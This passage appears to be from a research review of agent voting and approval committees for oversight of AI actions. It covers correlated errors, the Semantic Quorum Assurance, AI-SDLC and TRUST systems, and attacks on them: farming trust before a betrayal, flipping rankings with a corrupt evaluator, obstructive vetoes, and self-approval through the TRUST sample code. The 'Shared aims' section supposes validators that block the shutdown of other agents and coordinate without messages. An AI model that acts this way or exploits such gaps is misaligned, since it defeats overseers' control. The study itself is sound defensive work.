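The task probably matters most, because it determines whether agents can check each other's answers. An agent that receives a wrong answer to a mathematics problem can check the calculation and reject it. If any number is acceptable, an agent has nothing to check a saboteur's number against. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* instructed honest agents to move towards most of the others' numbers, but they did not know which of the others were honest.

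The measures differ just as much. In one arrangement that Zheng and colleagues tested with CP-WBFT, the agents formed a chain and could message only their neighbors. Three of the seven ended with the right answer, and the researchers counted every round as a success because the group's answer was right. Some of those rounds could have been failures by the standard of the number games, which require all honest agents to match.

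The comparison with traditional agents is also uneven. Zheng and colleagues gave the traditional agents fixed answers, and those agents were as accurate at the end as at the start. The corrupt traditional agents were always wrong, while the corrupt language-model agents were right on at least 57% of the mathematics problems when all agents could message one another. A group with six corrupt language-model agents can therefore easily outperform a group with four corrupt traditional agents, even if language models have no special resistance to bad information.

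The safety test provides better evidence because the weak models were usually wrong on it. When all agents could message one another, the share of members with the right answer rose from 27% to 74%, so several weak agents must have recognised a better answer when they saw it. But this depended on hearing the strong agent directly. The group's answer was right 80% of the time when all agents were connected, 20% when they were connected in a chain, and 10% when the others could communicate only through a weak agent at the centre.

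Results in the number games also vary more than the main findings suggest. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, the agreement rate with two saboteurs was 80% at the lowest setting for output randomness and 0% at the highest, with ten games at each setting. The researchers also tested a network in which some pairs of agents had no direct link. With up to four saboteurs, the most this network could tolerate according to classical theory, the agents usually agreed even without a filter.

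The results therefore differ mostly because the experiments tested different things. Language-model agents can resist a wrong answer they can check, and it is easy to stop small models from coordinating when there is nothing to check. Approving an action can resemble either case, depending on the evidence. If the evidence includes a list of restore points, a member can see that a saboteur's claim about the backups is false. If the only evidence is a folder name, the member has about as little to check as an agent choosing a number.

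### Attacks on the weights

An attacker can influence every weight and score in the four systems, but some attacks require more patience and inside knowledge than others.

Any rule that weights votes by members' self-reported confidence gives the most weight to the member that reports the highest confidence, so an attacker can gain influence by overstating its own. Sincere members can cause the same damage by being overconfident. Lee and colleagues tested CP-WBFT on 30 problems with four strong agents and different mixtures of weak agents and attackers. When all agents could message one another, the majority was right 33% of the time with one attacker and two weak agents, and 60% with three attackers and no weak agents. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that overconfident weak agents did some of the harm.

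An operator can reduce this problem by testing how often each member is right at each level of confidence it reports. If a member is right only 60% of the time when it claims to be certain, the protocol should treat "certain" as 60%. The log-odds formula then gives that member's vote a weight of 0.41 on a yes-or-no question. This does not stop a malicious member that behaves well during testing.

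A trust record is harder to fake, but a member can exploit it by behaving well until an important decision arrives. None of the four studies tested this attack. Luo and colleagues expect Byzantine members to misbehave inconsistently, which would make their trust scores fluctuate, but a careful attacker would avoid such fluctuations.

Suppose the operator estimates each member's accuracy after adding one imaginary correct vote and one imaginary wrong vote to its record, so that no estimate reaches 100%. A corrupted member with 98 correct votes out of 98 has an estimated accuracy of 99% and a log-odds weight of 4.60. If it then votes to delete the last backups and the vote is found to be wrong, its estimated accuracy falls to 98% and its weight to 3.90. This is still almost twice the weight of an honest newcomer with eight correct votes out of eight, which is 2.20. If nobody discovers that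 the vote was wrong, the corrupted member's weight does not fall.

Reducing a member's weight faster after a serious mistake would help with later decisions but not with the first betrayal. Keeping separate records for different kinds of action would be safer, because trust a member built up on hundreds of harmless requests would not count when it votes on a deletion.

Corrupt evaluators can do harm without giving extreme scores. Jo's corrupt evaluators backed an answer that contained an advertisement, and honest evaluators scored that answer at 39 or less. The corrupt evaluators would have done better to back a plausible wrong answer. One wrong answer in Jo's printed example got a combined score of 83.0, close to the winner's 88.2, and two honest evaluators gave it full marks.

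The ordinary median of the eight honest evaluators' totals is 90 for the best correct answer and 83.5 for that wrong answer. A ninth, corrupt evaluator can reverse this ranking by giving the wrong answer 100 and each correct answer the lowest score that any honest evaluator gave it. The wrong answer's median then rises to 85, and the best correct answer's falls to 84. Each of the corrupt evaluator's scores matches one that an honest evaluator gave. The geometric median might give a different result, but it can also shift when honest evaluators disagree.

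If the top two answers are only a few points apart, a single corrupt evaluator may be able to reverse them. A protocol could guard against this by requiring a minimum lead, and by asking more evaluators or handing the decision to a human when the lead is too small. This would not help if several honest evaluators shared the corrupt evaluator's misconception, because the wrong answer could then win by a wide margin.

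## Experiments on agents that fail together

The attacks in the last section needed at least one corrupt or unreliable member. A group can also adopt a wrong answer when every member is competent and honest, if the same thing misleads most of them.

### One cause that misleads all seven

Suppose seven agents vote on yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in only 0.27% of cases.

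Now suppose half of each agent's errors come from one shared cause, such as a misleading page in a manual that all seven consult. In 5% of cases, the page misleads all of them. In the other 95%, each agent is wrong independently about 5.3% of the time, so its overall error rate is still 10%. The majority is wrong in about 5% of cases, 18 times as often as before.

| Number of agents | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors shared |
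|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 5.02% |
| 21 | 0.00014% | 5.00% |

Going from 7 agents to 21 makes a wrong majority about 2,000 times rarer when errors are independent, but makes almost no difference with the shared cause. Weighting the votes doesn't help either, because all the agents are equally accurate, so the log-odds formula gives them equal weight in both cases.

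A stricter quorum is no better. If all seven members must agree, the group still adopts a wrong answer 5% of the time, and it adopts the right one only 65% of the time. A unanimous answer is wrong in 7% of cases, whereas a majority answer with at least one dissenter is wrong in fewer than 0.1%, because the shared cause always misleads all seven members. Real causes seldom mislead every member, so the contrast would be weaker in practice, but an operator who treats a unanimous answer as nearly certain is still assuming that the members err independently.

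### Why more copies do not help

In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu prove that adding copies of a model cannot reduce the error rate below the probability of a shared cause of error. Suppose a shared cause leads every copy to approve the same harmful proposal, and the copies have enough votes to meet the quorum by themselves. The proposal then passes whenever that cause occurs. Extra copies are affected by the same cause, so adding them does not make this outcome less likely. If the probability is 5%, a thousand copies are still wrong at least 5% of the time.

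The proof gives a minimum error rate, and it applies only if the copies can meet the quorum by themselves. Suppose four of the seven agents are copies, and the other three use different models and are independently wrong 10% of the time. With a quorum of 4, the shared cause alone can pass a harmful proposal in 5% of cases. With a quorum of 5, at least one of the other three must also be wrong, so the rate falls to 1.4%. With a quorum of 6, it falls to 0.14%, but more good proposals will also fail.

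In a weighted group, the effect of the copies depends on their combined weight. The database, security and compliance members of the database panel can together approve a proposal without the other members. If those three ran on the same model and the cause misled all of them, the minimum would apply despite their different roles and instructions.

### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers ran into this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system compares the programs' outputs so that one team's mistake does not decide the result. This works well only if the teams make different mistakes.

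John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 and found that programs from separate teams can fail on the same inputs. This probably happens because some inputs are difficult for almost any programmer. Keeping the teams apart therefore does not guarantee independent errors, and He and Yu draw the same lesson for committees of agents. Language models probably have more in common than separate teams do, because developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods.

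### Votes from copies of one model

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, measured what extra copies of an agent contribute. They asked five open models each yes-or-no question 25 times, which is much like asking 25 copies of one agent. The table compares the accuracy of a single answer with that of the majority answer on 100 factual questions from BoolQ and 35 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

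| Model | BoolQ, one answer | BoolQ, majority of 25 | Expert questions, one answer | Expert questions, majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 27.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 28.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 20.2% |

Most of the changes are tiny. Even the largest, a gain of 5.9 points for GPT-oss-20B, could be chance with only 100 questions.

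The scores on the expert questions are far below the 50% that guessing would give, partly because Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models of the time could answer. The test therefore consists largely of questions on which models fail together. It shows what voting does in such cases but not how common they are.

Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is, did not make the copies more independent. When the researchers raised it from 0.7 to 1.0, a model's most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases.

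### Votes from several models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues then pooled the answers of all five models, which gave 125 votes per question, and compared five ways of counting them. The simplest was a majority vote. Others followed the most confident answer, weighted votes by stated confidence, or weighted them by how popular the model expected its answer to be. No method consistently beat a single answer across the four tests. The researchers counted the votes afterwards, the models did not see one another's answers, and no action depended on the result.

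Weighting votes by confidence failed because stated confidence tracked agreement almost as closely as it tracked accuracy. A model's stated confidence tends to be higher when other models would give the same answer, so a confidence-weighted vote can strengthen a shared misconception.

The fifth method chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than the members predicted. Suppose a group votes on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. 80% wrongly vote "yes", and the members predicted on average that 92% would. "No" gets 20% of the votes when the group expected 8%, so the method picks "no". It works because some members know the answer and also know that most people get it wrong.

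Groups of language models rarely contain such a minority. On the expert questions, the opposite of the method's recommendation was right 80% of the time. The figures for individual models do not support the claim, in an appendix to the paper, that the method produced large gains on these questions.

All five methods also did no better than chance on 100 questions about events after the models' training. The researchers call this the clearest evidence against voting, but it seems weaker than their other evidence, because no way of counting votes could have helped if none of the models had useful information about those events.

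### The same wrong answer

On a yes-or-no question, two wrong agents always agree, because there is only one wrong answer. Mathematics problems allow many wrong answers, so agreement on one is better evidence of a shared error. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues ran models 200 times on each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. When more than one model was wrong, they settled on the same wrong answer on 53% of the problems.

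Each model also tended to repeat the same wrong answer. When a model's most common answer to a MATH problem was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of its wrong responses. On the harder AIME problems, the share was 20% to 63%. Ai and colleagues' weights for questions with many options assume that wrong answers are spread out. Wrong answers on MATH often weren't, so those weights would make a group overconfident.

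This experiment is relevant to voting, but it did not involve a committee decision. The 53% figure covers only problems on which several models failed, so it is not the rate at which a group would be wrong. Mistakes in a test's answer key can inflate such figures, because models that all give the right answer are then counted as sharing an error.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that found correlated errors among models. Kim and colleagues found that when different models get the same question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. Goel and colleagues found that errors become more correlated as models become more capable and as their training becomes more similar. If that continues, replacing every member of a committee with a better model would reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to outvote.

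### A limit for large groups

*The Honest Quorum Problem* assumes a cause that misleads every copy at once. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* describes a more gradual version, in which some questions are harder than others for all models.

Each model has a hidden score on each question and answers wrongly if the score falls below a cut-off. The score is

√ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × V

where U is a random number that all the models share and V is a random number of the model's own. Both come from a standard bell curve. A low U means that the question is hard for everyone. The correlation ρ sets how much the shared part matters, from 0 for independent models to 1 for models that succeed and fail together.

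In a very large group, the models' own parts cancel out, and only the shared part decides whether the majority is right. If each model is wrong with probability ε, the group's error rate approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the bell curve is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. No method of counting votes can do better, however many models vote, if all models are equally accurate and equally correlated.

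The researchers estimated ρ from real models' errors on three tests: medical questions (MedMCQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and judging whether film reviews are positive. The last column shows the formula's results for imaginary models that are each wrong 10% of the time.

| Test | Models compared | Estimated ρ | Lowest error rate for a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | same family | 0.7–0.8 | 6.3–7.6% |
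| MedMCQA | different families | 0.4–0.5 | 2.1–3.5% |
| MMLU | same family | about 0.8 | about 7.6% |
| MMLU | different families | 0.6–0.7 | 4.9–6.3% |
| Film reviews | all models, average | 0.90 | 8.8% |

Mixing families should therefore help considerably on the medical questions, less on general knowledge and hardly at all on film reviews. The researchers suggest that some reviews, such as sarcastic ones, are ambiguous. Different models then fail together because the review is unclear, and a new model would probably fail on it too.

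The formula fits the medical results well. The twelve models were right 74.6% of the time on average, and their average ρ was 0.55. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been wrong in about 4% of cases. The formula gives a minimum of 18.6%, and the actual majority was wrong 18.9% of the time. The match is this close partly by luck, since the models differed in accuracy, but the results show how misleading assuming independence can be.

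### How much diversity helped

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* also compares ways of choosing which models should vote. The researchers' method starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the one that provides the most new information about the correct answer. For the medical questions, it chose two models from OpenAI, then one each from Qwen, Moonshot and Google.

The table shows error rates, so lower is better. The chosen groups and the groups of most accurate models each had five models for MedMCQA and six for MMLU.

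| Who answers | MedMCQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 17.1% | 15.1% |
| Most accurate models, majority vote | 17.0% | 14.5% |
| Models chosen for new information | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| All 12 or 13 models, majority vote | 18.9% | 17.4% |
| All 12 or 13 models, weighted vote | 18.2% | 16.1% |

The chosen groups beat the best single model by 0.8 and 1.0 points. Those gains are about as large as the typical variation between test runs, so they are probably real but small. Asking every available model was worse than asking the best one, even when their votes were weighted.

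The researchers used thousands of questions with known answers to learn which answer was more likely to be correct for each pattern of votes in the chosen groups, rather than taking an ordinary vote. Few operators have that many past approvals with known outcomes.

Adding a different model to a group is useful only if that model is also reasonably accurate. For the medical questions, a standard selection method that penalises similarity chose a much weaker model, with an accuracy of 66%, as its second member. A majority vote among the five models it chose was wrong 22.0% of the time, five percentage points more often than a vote among the five most accurate models.

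*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports much larger benefits. Qwen3-235B produced 12 candidate answers to each question, and a panel of different models chose among them by agreement. This beat picking Qwen's most common answer on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points, and also beat using a single model as the judge. The paper attributes the advantage to the models making different errors, although it too finds that shared errors set a minimum error rate.

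The results probably differ because the tasks did. Members of the jury assessed existing answers, and a model can often check a solution that it could not have found. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* asked for one-word answers, and the latter told the models not to give reasoning, so both measured something closer to first impressions. An approval committee that reads and checks evidence might gain more from diversity than their figures suggest, as long as the evidence is enough to check the claim.

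Discussion does not reliably expose a shared error. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) finds that some small models reach confident agreement on false claims through discussion, and that the pattern of links between agents has little effect on the group's final beliefs. The experiment used models with at most 9 billion parameters and measured how strongly they believed a claim, but it did not include a vote. As a simple precaution, the paper suggests pairing copies of a model and checking whether they drift towards claims known to be false.

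None of these results isolates the effect of varying the prompt or the provider. Models from one family usually share a provider as well as a design and training data, so a comparison between families changes several things at once. He and Yu propose varying the model, prompt, provider, information source and tools one at a time, but have not reported results. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, they recommend that operators without such measurements treat validators from one model family as highly correlated, or even as if they always fail together.

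Using different models also doesn't help if every member reads the same outdated list of restore points.

### Shared biases

Models can favor the same answers even when no answer is correct. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and had models choose A, B, C or D in response to each. Some pairs agreed more often than chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

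The scale already accounts for two models both tending to choose the letter A, so the models must have reacted similarly to particular strings, though nobody had told them to match. The researchers conclude that similar training and design can produce agreement without any shared knowledge. Some agreement therefore carries no information, although it is hard to say how much this matters when members have real evidence to consider.

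Self-preference is a more troublesome bias for a committee. A model with this bias favours its own outputs, or those of its copies, when it judges several. Companies increasingly use language models to judge AI systems, often in panels, according to *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026). A judge may therefore have to assess work from its own model.

Even a modest bias can have a large effect on a vote. Suppose seven validators each approve 10% of harmful proposals, but 20% when the proposing agent uses the same model as they do. If their errors are otherwise independent, the majority approves 3.3% of harmful proposals from that agent, about 12 times the 0.27% it approves from agents using other models.

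Self-preference is easy to confuse with a shared mistake. If the database agent misreads "active", validators that use the same model may approve the deletion because they misread the word too, or because they find the agent's writing style convincing. An operator could test for the second cause by having another model rewrite the explanation without changing the facts or the proposed action. If approvals fall, the validators were probably responding to the style. Using a different model for the validators reduces both risks.

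### Shared aims

Better evidence can correct a shared mistake, but it may not change the vote of a member that favors a particular result. Suppose four of seven validators use a model that avoids shutting down other AI agents. They vote sensibly on storage, payments and access rights. When someone proposes to shut down a faulty agent, all four reject the proposal, so it cannot get a majority. The panel would still get an excellent score on a test without any shutdown proposals.

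The four validators would not have to exchange messages, because the same aim would lead them to the same vote. Models may also anticipate one another. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging which answer was correct. The models made these predictions on request, and none tried to manipulate a vote. But the result suggests that sealing votes and monitoring messages would not rule out coordination.

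The experiments by Jo and by Berdoz and colleagues used collusion that the experimenters had arranged, so they show how much damage coordinated members can do, but not how often models would coordinate without instructions.

The measurements of correlated errors do not answer that question either. Neither Denisov-Blanch and colleagues nor *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* gave the models a stake in the answers or asked them to judge their own work, so their figures do not measure self-preference, models protecting one another or secret coordination.

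An operator can guard against a shared aim by testing the panel on proposals that affect the agents themselves, such as shutting one down or reducing its permissions. The operator can also assume, when setting the Byzantine limit, that all members using the same model will fail together. A group of seven can tolerate two Byzantine members, so at most two should use the same model, which requires at least four models. This protects against an aim that only one model has, but not against one that several models acquired from similar training.

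## Tests of committees that approve or block actions

A committee that judges another agent's proposed action can approve a harmful action or block a safe one, and a rule that reduces one of these errors often increases the other. Three preprints from 2026 describe such committees, and the evidence for each system comes from its own designers.

### From a proposal to a panel

In Semantic Quorum Assurance, the system He and Yu illustrate with the database example, agents cannot run commands themselves. They submit each proposal as a contract, with supporting evidence. The sample contract in the preprint deletes old files from a folder of historical backups. One condition that must hold afterwards, "active-restores-exist", is supposed to protect the company's restore points, but it only counts backup volumes. An agent could empty the last volume and still satisfy the condition.

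Trusted software then scores how serious the consequences could be:

R₀ = max(B × P, γI, λD)

R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU)

All the quantities run from 0 to 1. B is the share of the infrastructure affected, P the level of privilege needed, I how irreversible the action is, and D how sensitive the data is. U is higher when the evidence is thin or out of date. The operator sets γ, λ and η. Because the formula takes a maximum, an irreversible deletion gets a high score even if it touches no sensitive data.

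Proposals with higher scores get more validators, with panels of two, four or seven in the prototype. The software, not the proposing agent, picks the validators from a register. It starts with those that have the most weight in the relevant field and skips any whose past errors are too strongly correlated with those of a validator already on the panel. It also requires a mix of model families and roles, and includes any role that has a veto over this kind of action. If no panel meets these requirements, the system rejects the proposal or hands it to a human.

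Each validator works without network access and gets a read-only copy of the system data for its role, so it can compare the agent's account with the actual state of the system. It returns a signed vote to approve or reject.

### The approval rule

The proposal passes only if it meets six conditions:

- The panel is exactly the one that the selection procedure produces.
- No two validators have an error correlation above a limit ε, which falls as R rises.
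- The approvals carry enough weight, as defined below.
- No validator with a veto rejects the proposal with a confidence of θ or more.
- Every validator's signature is valid.
- All votes refer to the same contract, the same evidence and the current state of the system.

For the weight condition, let w be a validator's weight and c its confidence, which the system adjusts to the validator's track record. Adding up only the validators that approve, the condition is

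w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … ≥ τ

The threshold τ rises with R, whereas SW4RM by default applies the same thresholds to every item.

He and Yu publish no numerical weights or thresholds, so this example uses invented ones. The database agent proposes to delete `/backups/active/`. The deletion is irreversible, so I is 1, and R₀ is 0.9 when γ = 0.9. The evidence has gaps, so U is 0.5, and the final score is 0.92 when η = 0.4. Suppose that τ is 7 at this score, that θ is 0.8, and that the security and dependencies members have vetoes.

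| Member | Weight | Vote | Confidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 3 | approve | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| Security (veto) | 2 | approve | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| Compliance | 2 | approve | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| Dependencies (veto) | 2 | reject | 0.85 | 0 |
| Cost | 1 | approve | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | | 7.2 |

The approvals reach the threshold, but the dependencies member's veto stops the deletion. If that member's confidence were 0.75, the deletion would run. Its rejection would have no effect because this rule, unlike the log-odds rule from voting theory, never subtracts rejections from the total.

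The rule also appears to require a signed vote from every validator on the panel, so a validator that never responds could block a proposal without vetoing it. Elsewhere, the preprint describes waiting only for enough responses, and it doesn't specify which requirement applies.

Finally, a gate repeats the selection and checks the votes. Only this gate can change the system. If the system has changed since the vote, the votes expire. The prototype tracks changes separately for each group of resources so that unrelated changes don't cancel each other's approvals. This could allow two changes that are each safe alone but harmful together. Suppose a company keeps one copy of its backups in each of two accounts, and two agents each propose to delete a different copy. Both panels could approve because the other copy still exists, and neither deletion would cancel the other's approval.

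### Results on 500 scenarios

He and Yu generated 500 scenarios from templates, covering databases, access and network security, and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. They labelled 310 as safe, 150 as unsafe and 40 as ambiguous. Of the unsafe ones, 96 follow patterns from public incidents. They set the weights and thresholds using 100 scenarios and tested on the other 400. The safety results cover the 250 safe and 120 unsafe test scenarios, each run five times.

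The last four rows of the table show the full system with one part removed.

| System | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed written rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Proposing agent checks its own work | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one small model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Without confidence weighting | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
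| Without the diversity requirement | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Without specialist roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The median delay was 1.45 seconds with two validators, 2.36 with four and 4.12 with seven. A check cost about half a cent for low-risk changes and eight cents for high-risk ones. The preprint compares these delays with an assumed median of 12 minutes for human review.

Specialist roles made a large difference to both kinds of mistake. Part of that difference may come from data access, because each role can read different system data and the preprint doesn't say what the generic validators could read.

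### What the comparison leaves out

The fall from 18.5% to 0.3% is impressive, but the first figure comes from a test in which the agent that proposed the change was also its only validator. He and Yu did not compare the committee with one independent validator, which is the obvious alternative. Their single-model panel used a compact model, while the full system could also use two of the strongest general-purpose models. The gap between 21.0% and 0.3% therefore reflects stronger models as well as more varied ones. A panel of seven copies of the best model would have been a fairer comparison.

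They also kept the risk-dependent thresholds in place throughout, so the test gives no evidence that these work better than a fixed threshold.

The 0.3% amounts to about two wrong approvals in 600 trials. The preprint gives a 95% interval of 0% to 0.8%, which may be too narrow because repeated runs of a scenario seem to have been counted almost as separate scenarios. Fixed rules give the same verdict every time, so five runs of a scenario provide no more information than one. With 120 unsafe scenarios, the interval for the fixed rules should be roughly 26% to 43%, but the preprint gives 30.5% to 38.9%.

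He and Yu labelled the scenarios by applying fixed tests to the system state, the proposed change and the evidence, then checked the results themselves. This is a more basic problem, because a program with the same tests and data could have got every scored case right without a committee. A committee is needed more for the ambiguous scenarios, such as replacing a database password without knowing whether the programs that use it are ready. A careful validator should reject or escalate these, but the preprint does not report what the panels did with them.

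The test also included no compromised validators or hidden instructions. In a separate simulation where validators' errors were fully correlated, unsafe approvals rose to 8.4%.

### How often a block would be a mistake

About a third of the scored test scenarios were unsafe. The share would probably be much lower in normal use, so a larger share of blocks would be mistakes. If 100 of 10,000 proposals were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, the full system would approve fewer than one unsafe proposal on average, but it would block about 307 safe ones. Three-quarters of its blocks would be mistakes, compared with about 6% in the test.

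By the same calculation, the system without vetoes would approve about 3.7 of the 100 unsafe proposals and block 257 safe ones. Vetoes therefore prevent about 3.4 unsafe approvals but block 50 more safe proposals. They are worthwhile if approving an unsafe proposal does more than about 15 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That is clearly true of deleting the last backups but perhaps not of restarting a test server, so it makes sense to reserve vetoes for serious actions.

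### Validators that always approve

*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) describes a system that controls how agents and people develop software together. Every validator has a veto. Each one passes a piece of work, gives a warning or blocks it, and a single block stops the work until a human decides. If no validator blocks the work but too few pass it, the agent gets a limited number of attempts to repair it.

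The researchers simulated a committee of five validators using random draws, not language models. Each honest validator was right 70% of the time. They replaced up to all five with compromised validators that approve everything, and measured how often the committee approved bad work under four voting rules.

The paper gives some results only in a chart, so the figures marked "about" come from a separate calculation. That calculation assumes that an honest validator that fails to block bad work is equally likely to warn about it or pass it, and its results match the published figures to within 0.2 percentage points.

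| Validators that always pass | All 5 must pass it | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Any 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.01% | about 0.05% | about 0.1% | about 0.2% |
| 1 | about 0.05% | about 0.3% | about 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 2 | about 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.2% | about 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.2% | about 7% | about 9% | about 9% |
| 4 | 14.8% | about 30% | about 30% | about 30% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Unanimity resists these attackers best, but the veto provides most of the protection under every rule. When one pass is enough for approval, a single compromised validator can supply it. Bad work still gets through only 0.8% of the time, because all four honest validators must fail to block it, and each fails 30% of the time (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%). This figure assumes that the validators make mistakes independently.

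The simulations also exposed a programming error that counted warnings as approvals, which made all the voting rules give the same results in early runs. A real committee with this error could look strict while approving work that most of its validators had doubts about.

### Validators that always block

When Prifti and colleagues instead made one validator block everything, the committee refused 100% of good work under all four rules. The veto protects the committee against validators that always approve, but it also lets any one validator stop all work.

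At this level of accuracy, even honest validators would refuse much good work. If all five must pass it, the chance of approval is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the committee initially refuses 83%. Even when one pass is enough, it refuses about 47%, assuming the same mix of warnings and blocks as in the paper's other simulations. Some of the refused work could pass after a repair, but nearly all of that 47% involves a block and goes straight to a human.

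Prifti and colleagues defend this design by arguing that a stall is easier to deal with than a wrong approval. A stall is visible, and the record shows which validator caused it and why, whereas a wrong approval can go unnoticed. This argument is good when the work can wait, as most software changes can, but weaker when delay is harmful. If a committee blocks every attempt to free disk space, for example, the disk fills up and the database may stop. He and Yu accept that humans may need a way to bypass the committee in emergencies.

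The paper also argues that each stall requires only one human decision. But a validator that blocks every proposal forces a human to decide on each one. An attacker could block harmless proposals until the reviewer stops reading them, then submit a harmful one.

According to the paper, the records would quickly identify a faulty validator, which is true if the validator blocked everything. But an honest validator in the simulated committee blocks about 12% of good work, so a compromised one that blocked one good proposal in eight would look normal, and it could choose to block the proposals that mattered most.

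One blocking validator stopped everything under all four voting rules, which conflicts with the paper's suggestion that another rule could reduce the damage. The paper's other remedy is more promising. An operator can limit a suspect validator to warnings, which removes its veto. If three passes are enough for approval, the simulated committee would then approve about 49% of good work, almost the same as before the attack. The operator still has to identify the right validator, and if all five validators must pass the work, that validator can still prevent approval just by issuing warnings.

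Semantic Quorum Assurance reduces the risk of a compromised member blocking a proposal by limiting vetoes to certain roles and requiring high confidence. A compromised security member could still veto a proposal, but a compromised cost member could not. Requiring two blocking votes would reduce the risk further, but the committee would then ignore a lone validator that noticed the last backups were at risk.

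### Sending work back for repair

In a test with real language models, Prifti and colleagues used a single validator that could return fixes for software bugs for revision but not block them. It checked whether each fix was small and relevant, and could send it back for up to four more attempts. On 191 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs, agents solved 50.3% when the same guidance was only in their instructions and 67.0% when the validator enforced it. A second scoring of the same fixes gave a smaller gain, from 49.2% to 60.7%.

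With a much weaker model, the validator did not clearly improve results, and 47 of 99 tasks used up all the attempts. Returning a proposal therefore avoids a stall only if the proposing agent can correct it. The test also provides little evidence about vetoes because, as Prifti and colleagues point out, a benchmark that counts every stall as a failure cannot measure the harm a stall prevents.

### Combining programs, models and people

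In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a network of paid auditors that checks AI reasoning and can also approve agents' actions. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who designed ACNBP.) The system breaks a chain of reasoning into segments. Programs check calculations and data formats, language models check ordinary steps, and human experts check the hardest or most ambiguous ones, so the three kinds of auditor do not vote together on a segment.

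Auditors vote in secret, and the weight of their votes depends on their stake, a deposit they can lose. A segment passes if auditors with at least 66% of its committee's stake approve. The system then combines the weighted results of all the segments, and every step on the main path to the answer must pass. Because stake also determines how likely an auditor is to join a committee, doubling an auditor's stake roughly quadruples its expected influence, even if its judgement is no better.

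The guarantees assume that programs are never wrong, that models are wrong 5% of the time, and that honest humans are wrong 30% of the time. They also assume that up to 10% of the humans are hostile and that none of the models are. Huang and colleagues call the error rates for models and humans empirical, but cite no measurements where they introduce the rates or use them in proofs. Assuming that no models are hostile is optimistic, given the risk of hidden instructions.

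One of the worked examples has an error. It considers five human auditors with equal stakes, at least four of whom must vote correctly, and reports that they pass a valid segment 84.7% of the time. A randomly chosen auditor votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The paper's own formula then gives

5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.39

so the committee would fail 61% of valid segments. It would also pass about 7% of invalid ones. The paper's safety theorem limits only how often valid reasoning fails the audit. It puts no limit on how often invalid reasoning passes, which is the more important figure for an agent that wants to delete backups.

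The payments could make this worse. An auditor earns a reward for agreeing with the final result and may lose part of its deposit for disagreeing. If only one auditor notices that a deletion would remove the last backups, it therefore has a financial reason to approve the deletion anyway if it expects the others to approve it.

For agents, *TRUST* requires approval before sensitive actions such as deleting files, transferring money or running arbitrary code. Auditors consider whether the action fits the agent's stated goal, has reasonable details and breaks any policy. According to the paper's description, approval takes a majority instead of 66% of the stake. The sample code requires only a list of at least two approvers, and it does not check that they are auditors, are different from each other or signed anything. Whoever calls the function supplies the list, so an agent with access to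 this code could approve its own request by entering two addresses.

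## Evidence from systems in use

The most useful field evidence would be a log of real votes by groups of agents, showing what each member saw, how it voted, and whether the approved actions later did harm. People could also review a random sample of blocked actions to judge which ones had been safe. No such log appears to be public. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 academic papers on AI agents and blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, and found only isolated studies of agents that take part in consensus or governance.

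### An AI voter and 3,383 past proposals

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) keeps its money and rules in programs on a blockchain. Its members vote on proposals, such as funding a project or changing a lending limit. According to *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026), a member's voting power is usually proportional to the number of tokens it controls. These votes are public, so researchers can replay them.

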